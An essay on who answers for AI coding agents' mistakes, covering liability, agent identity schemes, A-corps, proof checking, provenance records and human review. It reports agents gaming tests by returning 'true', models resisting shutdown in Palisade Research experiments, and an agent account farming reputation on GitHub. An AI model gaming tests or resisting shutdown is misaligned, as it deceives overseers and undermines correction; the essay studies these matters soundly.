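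A surety bond or compulsory insurance would help if it lasts. Many liability policies cover only claims made while the policy is in force. A firm that wrote the clock rules in one year and closed in the next would need separate cover for later claims, and someone would have to make it buy that cover before closing. Insurance may also make firms less careful unless premiums rise with their losses. The EU directive lets member states set up compensation schemes for people whose claims fail because the liable company is insolvent or no longer exists, but does not require them to.

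The remaining objection is that providers control the agent while their terms make users responsible for it. The provider trains the model, decides which tools the agent can use, and chooses when to retire it. Lind could not have changed any of that. Providers can reply that they did not choose the task or merge the result, and that Lind and Marsh could both have read the code. A provider that had to pay for every fault would also charge more for its agents or limit what they do. The developer of a model that anyone can download may have no control over it after release.

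Both sides are right about part of the work, which is a reason to divide liability according to what each party could have prevented. If an agent copies changeable rules into programs across many projects, the provider is in the best position to find the pattern and stop it. If an operator submits a change without reading it, the operator has been careless, whoever built the agent. To divide liability this way, a court would need evidence of what the agent did, what its operator asked for and whether the same mistake occurred elsewhere.

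Some of the technology for this exists. Srinivasan (2026) lists work on agent identity at NIST, the American standards agency, and common formats from the OpenTelemetry project for recording an agent's actions and decision points. These formats would help a court follow a chain of events from one company's system to another's, but someone must also keep the records. A claimant can sue under the EU directive nine years after a product reached the market, long after entries in GitHub's audit log have expired.

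## The view that the agent should have a lasting identity

Even with perfect records of what an agent did, a court may find nobody to pay damages. By the time the clocks change, Peter Lind may have given up programming, his employer may have closed, and the agent's session will have been over for two years. If the problem is that no party persists, one remedy is to create one that does, by giving each agent, or each group of agents working together, an identity that outlasts its sessions, with a record of its work and perhaps money of its own.

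The corporation is the obvious precedent. A company can replace every employee, manager and shareholder and still owe its old debts, because the law treats it as the same party throughout. Nobody has to show that the company has a single mind. The law could perhaps treat a changing group of AI sessions as one party in the same way.

A lasting identity would also address Matthias's worry about blaming people for what they did not control. Lind asked for a faster calendar and Helen Marsh read a change that looked safe, but the agent decided to copy the clock rules. A penalty on the agent's own funds and record would fall on the decision-maker. An agent that responded to such penalties would also have a reason to check whether governments ever change their clocks. A penalty cannot affect a session that has ended, so defenders of this view need something that lasts longer. Their proposals range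 from a serial number to a company run by AIs.

### What an agent's ID would contain

Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, propose the serial number. They would give an ID to each instance of an AI system, which is roughly one chat session with one user. The ID contains an identifier and some attributes. The identifier is a unique string, with one part for the system and another for the instance. The attributes can be any information that bears on the instance, and they suggest starting with these:

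- the system card, which is the developer's description of the system and its test results
- a database of incidents involving the system
- the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created

They compare the ID to an aircraft's tail number, which leads to the maintenance history of that particular aircraft.

The links between instances matter because agents delegate. In one of Chan and colleagues' scenarios, an agent running a telephone scam creates sub-agents with several providers. The telephone company records each sub-agent's ID, and the police follow the links back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police could probably also find them by tracing internet addresses, but more slowly.

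Under this scheme, the session ends but a record of it lasts. The proposal does not settle how long the ID should stay accessible afterwards, though it notes that banks must keep records for set periods. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that an ID would let people act against the one agent causing harm, much as an operating system can stop a single program. In the clinics' case, such action would come two years too late.

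### What a maintainer could learn from it

Suppose the calendar change had arrived with an ID issued by the agent's provider. Marsh could rely on the ID only if it had reached her unaltered, really came from the provider, and belonged to the instance that wrote this change, and if she trusted the provider. A digital signature can establish that the ID is genuine and unaltered, and a cryptographic link can establish that the ID and the code belong together. Marsh would have to decide for herself whether to trust the provider, and even an honest provider's information can be out of date. Chan and colleagues point out that by April 2024 OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating the model's system card.

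Marsh might not learn Lind's name from the ID. To protect privacy, the ID might leave the user out, or show the user only to the authorities, while the provider kept a private list matching IDs to accounts. Much of what she could learn from the ID therefore depends on the provider still existing.

| What Marsh wants to know | At the merge | Later, if Lind is gone | Later, if the provider is gone |
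|---|---|---|---|
| Is the ID genuine? | Yes, from the signature | Yes | Yes, if the project saved the ID and the provider's public key |
| Did this instance write the code? | Yes, from the link to the code | Yes | Yes, if the project saved that too |
| Who directed the agent? | The provider can look it up | A name, but nobody who replies | Unknown, unless the ID included it |
| Has the system caused trouble elsewhere? | The incident database shows it | The same | Only what somebody copied in time |
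| Has anyone reported the ID stolen? | The provider can say | The same | Nobody can say |

After both have gone, Marsh can still prove that a particular instance wrote the clock rules, but she has nobody to ask or bill. The risk of a stolen ID also becomes more serious with time. If someone else's agent had used a stolen ID, the person the ID identified would have trouble showing this once the provider's files were lost. Chan and colleagues warn that relying too much on IDs could lead to false accusations, and say that an ID should probably not be the only evidence in an investigation.

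### Standards for agents inside companies

Work on common standards has started, mostly for a different problem. In February 2026, NIST used *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) to ask industry, among other things, whether an agent's identity should last only for a task or be fixed. Software development is one of the uses considered, but the planned project covers agents inside a company, where the company controls both the agent and the systems it enters. It leaves for later agents from untrusted outside sources, which are the kind volunteer maintainers have to deal with.

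NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a talk Galluzzo was due to give on 10 November. The announcement still described the demonstration project as planned. The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (the page now uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", in place of "AI"), offers a summary of the responses and still invites comments.

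NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August, recommends that every agent have its own identifier, tied to the user or system that operates it. Many people now give an agent their own password, so nobody can tell afterwards whether the person or the agent acted. The post also recommends that an agent's credentials, the keys and tokens it uses to prove its identity, last no longer than the agent does, because thieves can use long-lived ones. Both recommendations are sensible, and a permanent register entry would resolve the tension between them by recording which short-lived credentials belonged to which operator.

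The OpenID Foundation develops standards for logging in to websites. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper written for the foundation, South (2025) finds that existing standards work well when one organisation controls everything but may fall short when an agent crosses from one organisation to another. He warns that each vendor could build its own incompatible identity system. He also notes that no popular protocol supports an agent that works for several people with different permissions, as an agent in a shared codebase often does. In March 2026, the foundation addressed security in its response to a separate NIST inquiry, described in *OIDF responds to NIST on AI agent security* (OpenID Foundation, 2026).

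Identifying agents was also a recurring theme when the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, met in San Francisco in November. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, came away asking why anyone wants to identify agents. In most of this work the purpose is access control, which means checking whether an agent may do a particular thing for a particular person now. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, doubts that identity is enough even for that, since knowing which agent is making a request does not tell you whether to allow it. People who write access standards also have no particular reason to address whether anyone will answer for the agent's work in two years.

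### The agents that vanished from the home network

The most ambitious proposal comes from Arbel and colleagues. In their case of the vanished agents, set in 2030, a man lets a Claude agent fix his slow internet. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults a service built on GPT-7, and sends a cluster of small, cheap Qwen agents to examine nearby access points. Three months later the FBI comes to his door, because his network has been using other people's connections, including a defence contractor's. By then the Qwen agents are gone, an outside mapping service that they consulted blames its users' data, and nobody will claim the Claude that approved the routing. It is unclear how many AI actors there were, because the eighteen Claudes might be one agent or eighteen, and the Qwens might be agents or merely parts of one.

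Arbel and colleagues consider thin identity, the link from each action to a human, necessary but not enough. They imagine a Wal-Mart employee who goes on a killing spree in a legal system that could punish only Wal-Mart. The employee could have chosen not to kill, while the company could have prevented the killings only by watching everyone all the time. People use agents to avoid watching every step, so the law should be able to give the agent itself a reason to behave.

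That requires thick identity, which the paper illustrates with a pair of twins. Betty misbehaves and Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna changes nothing. If the twins are content as long as either of them succeeds, the problem is worse, because Anna will happily confess so that Betty can carry on. The law should treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second. So a penalty works only if it falls on everything that shares the wrongdoer's goals, and nobody can tell from outside which AI sessions share them.

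The comparison with the employee has a weakness. The employee still exists after the crime and has a life that prison would spoil. The agent that wrote the clock rules no longer exists and has no such life, so something has to produce a lasting agent before thick identity can recognise one.

### How an A-corp would work

One proposal is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its owners would have to disclose who they are. When they founded the company, they would give a manager AI a private key, a secret code that produces signatures nobody else can forge. The manager could then issue tokens that give other AIs limited authority. In the home network, one Claude might be allowed to inspect the settings but not change them, and another to spend up to $100.

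A public registry would list each A-corp's owners and the public keys that match its signatures, so a bank could check a signature in a fraction of a second. If a signed action caused harm, investigators could trace the token to the manager's key, the key to the A-corp and the A-corp to its owners. The law would not recognise any AI below the level of the company. An A-corp could not argue that one of its sub-agents had exceeded its instructions, and nobody would have to decide whether two sessions were the same agent.

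If Lind's agent had belonged to an A-corp, its signature would still be in the project's history when the bookings went wrong, and the clinics could use it to find out whom to contact. This part of the proposal is convincing, as long as the agent signs. An agent that acts without a certificate is as hard to trace as before. This is one reason Arbel and colleagues eventually want the law to require agents to present credentials and businesses to check them. They suggest that anyone who fails to check might share the liability. Applied to a free software project, that rule would make Marsh liable for accepting an unsigned pull request, unless GitHub did the checking for her.

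### Why the A-corp is supposed to become one agent

A certificate gives a group of AIs one name but does not unify their goals, so the proposal relies on money to do that.

Any agent with a goal needs resources, above all computing power, since an AI with none cannot run. Arbel and colleagues call this the resource constraint. If the A-corp holds the resources, a fine that shrinks its funds interferes with its managers' goals. The argument requires an AI to have a goal that is still unmet when the fine arrives, but it doesn't require the AI to fear anything. Two of their examples, a vending machine and a warehouse, need restocking indefinitely. The clinics' agent had finished its task once the calendar was faster, so no later fine could interfere with it. The constraint therefore applies to a manager AI that runs a coding business for years, but hardly at all to a session that fixes one issue.

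They have also built an online simulation in which language models change their behaviour as the legal penalties change, which supports the claim that models can take a known penalty into account. But the clock rules were a mistake that nobody had noticed, so a penalty could have prevented the mistake only by making the agent check more carefully.

The next step in the argument is that a manager has reason to share full control only with AIs that have the same goals. The law will treat whatever an AI with broad powers signs as the company's own act, so a manager that gives such powers to an AI with different goals may lose everything. For example, if one Claude must book a flight to Istanbul and another wants the user to fly to Copenhagen, the first can let the second research cars to the airport and nothing else. If every manager is this careful, the company as a whole will behave like a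 single agent with consistent aims, and outsiders will not need to know how many AIs are in it.

This works only if the manager can tell what goals other AIs have. Arbel and colleagues admit that it may not be able to, and may not even know its own goals. They then rely on selection, arguing that A-corps that trust the wrong AIs will waste their money and die out, leaving the coherent ones.

Selection of this kind would probably remove companies whose AIs fight over the funds. It is much less reliable at removing careless companies, because the losses from careless work can arrive late. Suppose two A-corps each write 1,000 changes in a year for $100 apiece. One spends $20 on checking each change and makes no costly mistakes. The other checks nothing, and one change in a hundred causes a $10,000 loss two years later. The careful company ends the year with $80,000 and the careless one with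 $100,000, so the careless one can buy more computing power and take on more work. The later claims against it total $100,000, and selection works only if it still has the money to pay them.

### Whether the money would still be there

In a footnote, Arbel and colleagues concede that an owner might take all of an A-corp's assets as dividends and wind it down. They are concerned there with how this would affect the AIs' motivation, and they reply that the owner of a profitable A-corp might prefer to keep it going and let its AIs use some of the assets for their own goals, as a kind of salary. The owner's ability to empty the company is a bigger problem for the clinics, because Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, at least as a starting point. The careless owner who withdraws $100,000 and closes the company before the claims arrive therefore ends up $20,000 better off than the careful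 one.

Courts can already make owners pay personally if they gave a company too little capital or mixed its money with their own, and creditors can recover assets that someone moved to avoid paying them. Arbel and colleagues want courts to develop such rules aggressively for A-corps. The rules are easiest to apply to owners who behaved suspiciously. Someone who took ordinary profits for two years and closed the business before anyone knew about the clock rules looks like any other retired small-business owner.

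The AIs in charge might also spend all the company's assets. According to the paper, if two AIs with rival goals both gain broad powers, each has reason to spend the assets before the other does. A manager that expects to lose a lawsuit bigger than the company's funds also has reason to spend early, since claimants can't reach what it has already spent on its goals.

An owner could also start again under a new name. Arbel and colleagues list evasion by switching identities among the objections they will answer, but their replies do not address it. They argue that the cost of registering and funding each A-corp would discourage owners from creating one for every instance, and observe that AT&T has not split itself into millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. How much the cost would discourage owners depends on the fee and the minimum capital, which they do not set.

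An A-corp with a good reputation and regular customers would probably pay for its old mistakes, or at least repair them, for the same reasons an established company does. An A-corp that is failing or about to close might not, so the clinics would again need a bond or insurance that stays in force after the company closes. A bond pays whether or not the agent has a lasting identity, so in these cases the A-corp itself contributes little beyond its entry in the registry.

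### Argentina's bill

*Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a similar proposal, a bill from President Javier Milei's government that would create a "non-human corporation". AI agents or robots would run the corporation, which could sign contracts and hold assets. The bill goes further than the A-corp, which must have human owners, by making human shareholders optional.

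The company still needs two humans. Even in the most autonomous form, which keeps its records on a blockchain, a human legal representative has to act for the company wherever a person's signature is necessary. The representative also gives a court somebody to summon, which Rajagopalan thinks is missing when an agent becomes a legal person by itself. The second human is the promoter, who sets the company up and has unlimited liability for its obligations at formation, according to legal analyses of the draft that Stanciuc cites. If that liability covers only obligations from the company's formation, it would not cover a fault in code that the company wrote a year later, and the clinics could again recover only what the company had in its account.

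When Stanciuc wrote on 3 July 2026, the bill was still before Argentina's Congress. The US states of Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise companies whose members govern them through software, and Arbel and colleagues consider an A-corp a modest step from there.

### When the model behind the name changes

If Lind's agent had a lasting identity, its provider could still replace the model a year later. Whether the clinics would then be dealing with the same agent depends on what was supposed to last.

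| What stays the same | Could it explain the clock rules? | Could it repair them? | Could it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Only by reading the code, as any model could | Yes, while the provider still runs it | No |
| The instance | Best of the four, if the provider saved the session and can still run the model | Yes, on the same conditions | No |
| The account | Only from its log | Yes, through a new session | Only if the person behind it does |
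| The legal entity | From its records | Yes, by assigning an agent or a programmer | Yes, if it has the money |

No candidate in the table meets every need. The instance has the best claim to be the author, because its context holds the instructions and the steps that led to the copied rules. It is also the hardest to keep, because someone would have to store the session and keep a retired model in working order to reload it. The reloaded session's explanation could still be wrong. The legal entity is easy to keep and can pay, but it would have to go through the files to explain the code, much as a company does to explain a former employee's work.

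Chan and colleagues would change the system's part of the ID whenever the underlying model changes. They tentatively suggest that a reloaded session keep its old ID, since its history may explain how it behaves. Arbel and colleagues compare an agent that gradually receives new weights, instructions and conversations to the Ship of Theseus, whose planks are replaced one by one until none of the originals is left. Under their A-corp proposal, no one has to decide when the old agent ends, because the agent survives as long as the company does.

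These answers suit different purposes, and a register could easily hold both. A maintainer who learns that one model tends to copy changeable rules into programs needs to find everything that model wrote, under any name. A record of the company alone would not show when the company changed models. A clinic sending a bill needs to know which company to send it to, whatever model that company uses now.

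It is less clear whether a penalty can influence a model that has taken over an earlier model's account. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments in which Palisade Research, a safety group, tested whether models would resist being shut down. OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, resisted less when the instruction referred to shutting down "the machine" instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted did so more when they were told that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models extend a kind of self-interest to their copies. This is slight evidence, because small changes of wording can alter a model's behaviour for many reasons, and a newer model under an old name isn't a copy anyway. A fine for the clock rules would affect the successor only by leaving it less money to work with.

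### Agents that build a reputation

A lasting name could be useful to maintainers well before anyone goes to court. Marsh's decision about a pull request depends heavily on whether the contributor will come back, and a record of a hundred good changes and two years of prompt repairs under one name would help her judge that. The agent could lose that reputation by neglecting its work, so the name would serve somewhat like a deposit.

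People can also build such a record in order to exploit it. The 2026 reports of "reputation farming" by AI agents go back to a post that Socket, a software security company, published in February. An account called Kai Gritun had emailed Nolan Lawson, a Socket engineer who maintains the database PouchDB, introduced itself as an autonomous AI agent and offered to contribute. Socket found that the account was days old and had already opened about a hundred pull requests across almost as many projects, some of which had accepted its code. Its GitHub profile did not mention that it was an AI. Socket was less worried about the code than about how quickly an agent could gain trust that someone might later misuse or sell.

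The case is an early warning rather than an actual attack, but a human has already carried out this kind of attack. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to xz, a widely used compression tool, for more than two years, became one of its maintainers, and then hid a back door in it, which another programmer discovered in 2024. That took patience, and one person can maintain only a limited number of false identities by hand. With agents, one operator could build up dozens at once and have them all do helpful work until the operator wanted to use them for something else.

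A verified ID would help against part of this. Marsh could see that the contributor was an agent, and she might learn from a register that forty friendly contributors had the same owner. She still would not know what the owner intended. Chan and colleagues expect people to hesitate before lending an ID because the borrower could permanently damage its reputation. That gives owners a reason to be careful only if they want to keep using the ID, not if they plan to abandon it after one attack or sell it. A sale might also leave no trace if the buyer took over the account.

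A reviewer can infer less from an agent's record than from a person's, even if the record is accurate, because the next change under the same name may come from a model that wrote none of the earlier ones. Marsh could reasonably review changes under a name with a good record sooner, but she would still have to read the code.

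## The view that records and checks can replace the author

If Helen Marsh has to read every change anyway, it matters less who wrote it. People ask an author questions when the work doesn't answer them. A reader who could check a result, learn the reasons for it from a record, or easily have it made again would seldom need the author, and little would be lost when an agent's session ended. On this view, projects should stop looking for somebody to stand in for the agent and work on better records and checks instead.

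The clinics' case supports this view. Suppose a small program had compared the copied clock rules with the official ones every night. It would have reported a difference as soon as the official rules changed, and Marsh could have corrected the table before the clinics booked anyone an hour off. She would not have needed to know about Peter Lind or his agent. Lind would have been less useful to her than the program, since he may have forgotten or misremembered the change.

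### What a proof checker guarantees

The view is most convincing in mathematics, where people and AI systems can write proofs in a programming language called Lean. A small program called the kernel accepts a theorem only if every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier theorems. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, says that mathematicians love being able to work together "even with people that they never met before". They can use a proof without trusting its author, whether that is a stranger or an agent whose session has ended. The graduate student who doubts a sign in 2036 could run the checker instead of writing to OpenAI.

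She could do so for fewer than half of the October papers. According to the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45 percent of them came with some Lean code, and the three that OpenAI withdrew did not. She would also have to check that the theorem in the code is the theorem in the paper. The post uses the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. A careless version in Lean would be false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove that version, so the mistake would be noticed. A mistake that made the statement too easy to prove would be more dangerous, because Lean would accept the proof.

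The October release has a milder form of this problem. For around 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. For example, the paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, comes with code whose main theorem is the paper's Corollary 5.4.

Comparing statements can take a few minutes or many months. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The definitions behind the theorem's statement fill about 5,600 lines. The Xena post says its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest definitions carefully. The best evidence that they are right is that the proof works, since a wrong definition would probably have broken it.

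*Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, makes the same distinction between proving a statement and proving the intended one. It treats AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed like proofs written to deceive, and recommends the strictest of four checks for them.

| Check | What it adds | What the reader still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Tick marks in the editor | The proof of this theorem has no gaps | The statement, and the honesty and axioms of the imported libraries |
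| List of axioms | Nothing beneath the theorem has gaps or relies on extra axioms | The statement, and the honesty of the libraries |
| Running the stored proofs through the kernel again | Nobody added a theorem without the kernel checking it | That no code changed what the statement means |
| Comparison with a statement the reader supplies, using several checkers | Protection against proofs built to deceive | The supplied statement, the comparison tool and its sandbox, Lean's logic, and that the checkers do not all fail at once |

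Two proof checkers can both accept the same invalid proof. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about number sequences, and both Lean and an independent checker accepted it. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the proof exploited two unrelated bugs, one in Lean's kernel and one in a slightly outdated copy of the other checker. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, writes that he knows of no case where an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed.

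The developers fixed the kernel within days, and Lean now also comes with a checker called con-leche, which Claude wrote and proved consistent under close human supervision (de Moura 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). *Riemann con leche* (Breitner 2026) reports that mathematicians used con-leche to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November. When a proof passes such checks, a reader mostly needs to examine the statement and its definitions.

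Even a formal proof needs some upkeep. The website behind Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* tested its own 26 Lean files and found that two no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean. The student in 2036 may therefore need a ten-year-old copy of Lean as well as the proof. Thirteen statements on the website's pages also claimed more than the files proved.

She may also want to know why the proof works, and a checker can't help her with that. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which govern the flow of fluids, as mostly incomprehensible, although its Lean version leaves little doubt that the result is correct. The paper also describes a team that received AI-written code for a theorem about packing spheres, found that cleaning it up was more trouble than it was worth,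 threw it away and wrote its own with AI's help. Whoever signs a paper with such a proof can vouch for its truth by running Lean, but may be no better able than the student to answer a question about its ideas.

### Rebuilding code instead of keeping it

Most programs have no theorem to check, so people who hold this view rely on specifications and tests. Di Santi (2026), in *The Obsolescence of High-Level Code*, argues that developers could maintain the specification and let agents generate the code from it. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) would have reviewers audit the specification instead of the code. If the calendar broke, Marsh could delete it and have an agent write a new one without finding out why the old session had copied the clock rules.

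Mindstone, a software company, has done something close to this on a large scale. Its *Can You Trust Code No Human Wrote?* reports that agents replaced 86 connected services, about 500,000 lines of code, with a single program of about 231,000 lines. The migration took about two weeks. Two AI models had estimated that a human team would need six to seven months. The old system served as the specification, and the team ran the same tests on both versions. Treude (2026), in *Disposable Implementations*, adds that the team had to discard the first set of generated tests because they checked nothing, and that passing the same tests shows only that the two versions agree on the cases tested. Mindstone did this once, with the old code to copy, which is easier than rebuilding from a specification alone.

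A team at StrongDM, which makes security software, has rules that humans must not write code or review it, according to McCarthy (2026) in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*. The team found early on that agents would cheat on narrow tests by writing code that just returned "true". It now often keeps its test scenarios outside the codebase, where the agents can't rewrite them. It has also built working imitations of services such as Slack and Google Docs so that it can run thousands of scenarios an hour. McCarthy gives no figures for defects or outages, so it is hard to say how well this works. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* finds it striking that a company selling security would see human review as an obstacle.

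The published experiments on rebuilding are small or discouraging. Treude describes one in which Thomas Bartz-Beielstein deleted a 239-line module from a forecasting library and had Claude Opus 5.5 rebuild it three times from records of its purpose, decisions and expected behaviour. All three versions passed all 37 evaluations. But the records and evaluations came to 805 lines, more than three times as long as the module, and somebody has to keep them up to date instead of the module.

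In *The Code of Theseus*, Sas, Mitrović and colleagues (2026) had an agent rebuild 29 Python libraries. The new versions passed only about a third of the tests that the agent had not seen. Giving the agent fuller design documents made the structure more like the original but did not significantly change the pass rate. A language model had written those documents from the old code, so documents written by people who knew what the libraries were for might have worked better.

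Old code can also contain knowledge that nobody wrote down. Treude imagines a service whose developers added a safeguard after an outage but never documented or tested it. A rebuilt version passes every test but lacks the safeguard. At the clinics, a rebuild could instead repeat the original mistake. If the specification asked for a fast calendar that shows local time, and the tests used today's clock rules, a new session might copy those rules into the program again.

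Rebuilding the code early can reveal such gaps. *AfterVibe* (Paltenghi and Chandra, 2026) recovers a specification from a finished coding session, and a second agent then tries to make the same change from it. In *The Spec Can Come Later*, Fowler (2026) likes this approach because the second attempt shows whether the developers wrote down what they learned from the first. If Lind had rebuilt the code in the week of the merge, he could still have supplied whatever was missing.

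### A rounding rule that passes every test

Some mistakes survive both tests and rebuilding. In another invented example, a company sends text messages for shops at 1.6 cents each. Its contracts require it to add up the month's charges and round the total to the nearest cent. An agent writes a billing program that instead rounds the price of each message to 2 cents before adding. A shop that sends 500 messages a month pays $10 instead of $8. With 3,000 such customers, the company overcharges by $6,000 a month, or $216,000 over three years.

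The agent also wrote the tests, which expect one message to cost 2 cents and ten to cost 20. They all pass, and a program rebuilt from them would make the same mistake. Even a Lean proof could show only that the program always rounds the charge for each message correctly. In *Spec-Driven Development*, Eisele reports a real case in which tests missed a changed rule. When he changed a period in a shopping cart's design from 30 days to 90, the old tests still passed and every link between requirements and tests stayed intact.

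To find out why the program rounds as it does, the company would turn to its provenance records. Software projects already have good tools for some of these, built mainly to stop attackers from tampering with programs:

- Sigstore lets a developer or an automated build sign a file through an ordinary login, and enters the signature in a public log. It establishes which account signed exactly this file, and when.
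- SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) sets levels of security for building software. Its provenance document identifies the system that built a file and the source code it used, and at the higher levels the build service signs the document itself.
- in-toto covers the whole sequence of steps. A project states which steps must happen and who may perform them, and each performer signs a list of the files that went in and came out. A user can then verify that the steps took place as planned and that nobody swapped a file in between.

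Applied to the billing program, these tools would give accurate answers to questions the company isn't asking.

| Record | What it shows about the rounding rule |
|---|---|
| Sigstore signature | Which account signed the release that contains it |
| SLSA provenance | Which source code and build system the release came from |
| in-toto record | That authorised people or programs carried out the required steps |
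| The tests | That rounding each message was deliberate |
| The contract | That the rule is wrong |
| The stored agent session | What the agent had read, and what its operator had asked for, before it wrote the rule |

Only the session can show where the rule came from. It might show that the operator asked for it, or that the agent found no rule and used a common default. Or it might show that the agent read "charges are rounded to the nearest cent" in an old price list and assumed each message was a charge. In that case, the company could correct the list and look for other programs whose agents had read it.

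Sessions have limits as evidence. An agent's stated reasons are not always what produced its choice, so the record of what it read and did is more reliable than its explanation. Sessions can also contain passwords and customers' data, so companies have a reason to delete them. Many projects never save them. Treude cites a study that found that projects running agents in automated loops rarely keep the loops' state files with the code. According to its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published ten summaries of the model's reasoning with its 722 manuscripts. A one-line comment in the billing code, such as "rounds each message, following the price list", would take seconds to write and last as long as the code.

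### Measuring who contributed to the harm

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, want records that do more than preserve events. The records should make it possible to measure how much each party contributed to a harm, tie that measurement to what the agent did and what each party knew, and arrive early enough for someone to stop the agent. They define a party's causal contribution as a difference between two probabilities:

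contribution = P(harm, given what happened) − P(harm, given the same events without that party's part)

Suppose the messaging company reruns the billing task 20 times with the old price list, and the agent rounds each message in 18 runs. With a clearly worded list, it does so in 3 of 20. The contribution of the person who wrote the old list is the difference between the two rates, 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75. That person bears a share of the responsibility only if someone in the same role could reasonably have foreseen the harm. Any share that no party bears goes to institutions that could have closed the gap, for instance through standards or compensation schemes, but did not.

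This handles Matthias's responsibility gap neatly but does not quite remove it. If nobody could have foreseen the harm and no institution could have prevented it, the formula leaves a share of responsibility that no one bears. People must also decide what counts as foreseeable, and Hu and colleagues accept that software can't do this for them.

They tested the early-warning part on four sets of agent tasks. Their monitors did considerably better than chance at picking out runs that would fail, often before the run ended. Such a monitor would probably have missed the rounding rule, because that run passed its tests and looked like a success. For work that fails years later, rerunning the task seems more useful, but that requires the original model.

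### Whether anyone could ask the old model

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, Anthropic promises to preserve the weights of every publicly released model, and of models it uses significantly itself, for at least as long as the company exists. Before retiring a model, Anthropic interviews it about its development and use, and keeps the answers with a report. Claude Opus 3, retired in January 2026, was the first model to go through the whole process, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

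The commitments do not include public access. Anthropic says the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in proportion to their number, though it hopes to bring past models back at some point. The interviews would not help the messaging company either, because they concern the model in general and not a billing program it once wrote.

Other providers have promised less. OpenAI and Google publish shutdown dates for models on their platforms and recommend replacements. When Anthropic announced its commitments in November 2025, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that they went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs. Models with downloadable weights are easier to keep because a company can store its own copy.

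Even with the weights, the company could not simply ask the old model why it rounded each message. A coding session does not normally change a model's weights, so without the saved session the old model would have no record of its work on the billing program. Its answer would be a guess based on the code, just as a newer model's would be, and the company might mistake that guess for a memory.

If the company had saved the session transcript, anyone could find the price list in it without asking the old model. The old model is more useful for experiments like the 20 reruns. The company can't use a newer model for these because it may read the same sentence differently. The experiments also require the original instructions, files and tools, so keeping the old model's weights helps only if the company has kept those too.

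### A record cannot repair or pay

The main objection is that a record will not correct the rounding rule or refund $216,000. If the company has closed, the shops may know why they overpaid and still get no refund. Bovens's point about openness also applies, since somebody has to examine the record and be able to demand something because of it.

Defenders of this view can reply that human authors seldom paid for the losses their mistakes caused either, and that other programmers often corrected those mistakes. Good records make it easier to compensate for the losses and correct the mistakes. The project's history shows when the rule came into use, the message logs show what each shop should have paid, and the session record shows which other programs to check.

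The reply works well for a company that has money, staff and customers who can complain. It is weaker for the clinics' free program, where someone could use the records to trace the fault completely, and Marsh would still have to repair it and the clinics would still bear the loss. The nightly check on the clock rules has the same weakness, because its warning would go to Marsh, and if she had left the project, perhaps nobody would read it.

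## Whether human approval means that someone took responsibility

A pull request, like the warning about the clock rules, helps only if somebody reads it. Peter Lind signed the calendar change and Helen Marsh merged it, so both names are in the project's history. People who think the submitter should answer for the work, and many who think the operator should be liable, assume that a person who approved a change could have judged it. Critics say that someone who approves dozens of agent-written changes a day is mostly clicking a button, so their name in the history is little evidence that they judged the change.

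### When changes arrive faster than people can read them

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, turn this criticism into a model in which an approver needs both authority and capacity. Authority is the formal right to make the decision. Capacity is the ability to understand, in the time available, what a change does and how it might fail, well enough to answer for it. A responsibility vacuum exists when a decision has taken effect and no one person had both. This differs from Matthias's responsibility gap, which arises because nobody could have predicted what the machine would do. A vacuum can arise even when the code is easy to understand, because nobody had time to read it.

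In the model, changes that need approval arrive at a rate G, and people can properly verify them at a rate H. A company can raise G by running more agents at once, while H grows at best in proportion to the number of reviewers. As long as G is no larger than H, reviewers can understand what they approve. Once G passes some multiple of H, which Romanchuk and Bondar call τ, reviewers have too little time to understand each change and rely instead on signs such as passing automated tests. They call this "ritual review", and it leaves the same record as a careful reading.

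Suppose a team's five reviewers can each spend two hours a day on review, and understanding a typical change takes 30 minutes. H is then 20 changes a day. If nobody can learn enough about a change in less than 15 minutes, τ is 2.

| Changes per day (G) | G divided by H | Time available for each | Share the team could read properly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.75 | 40 minutes | All |
| 20 | 1 | 30 minutes | All |
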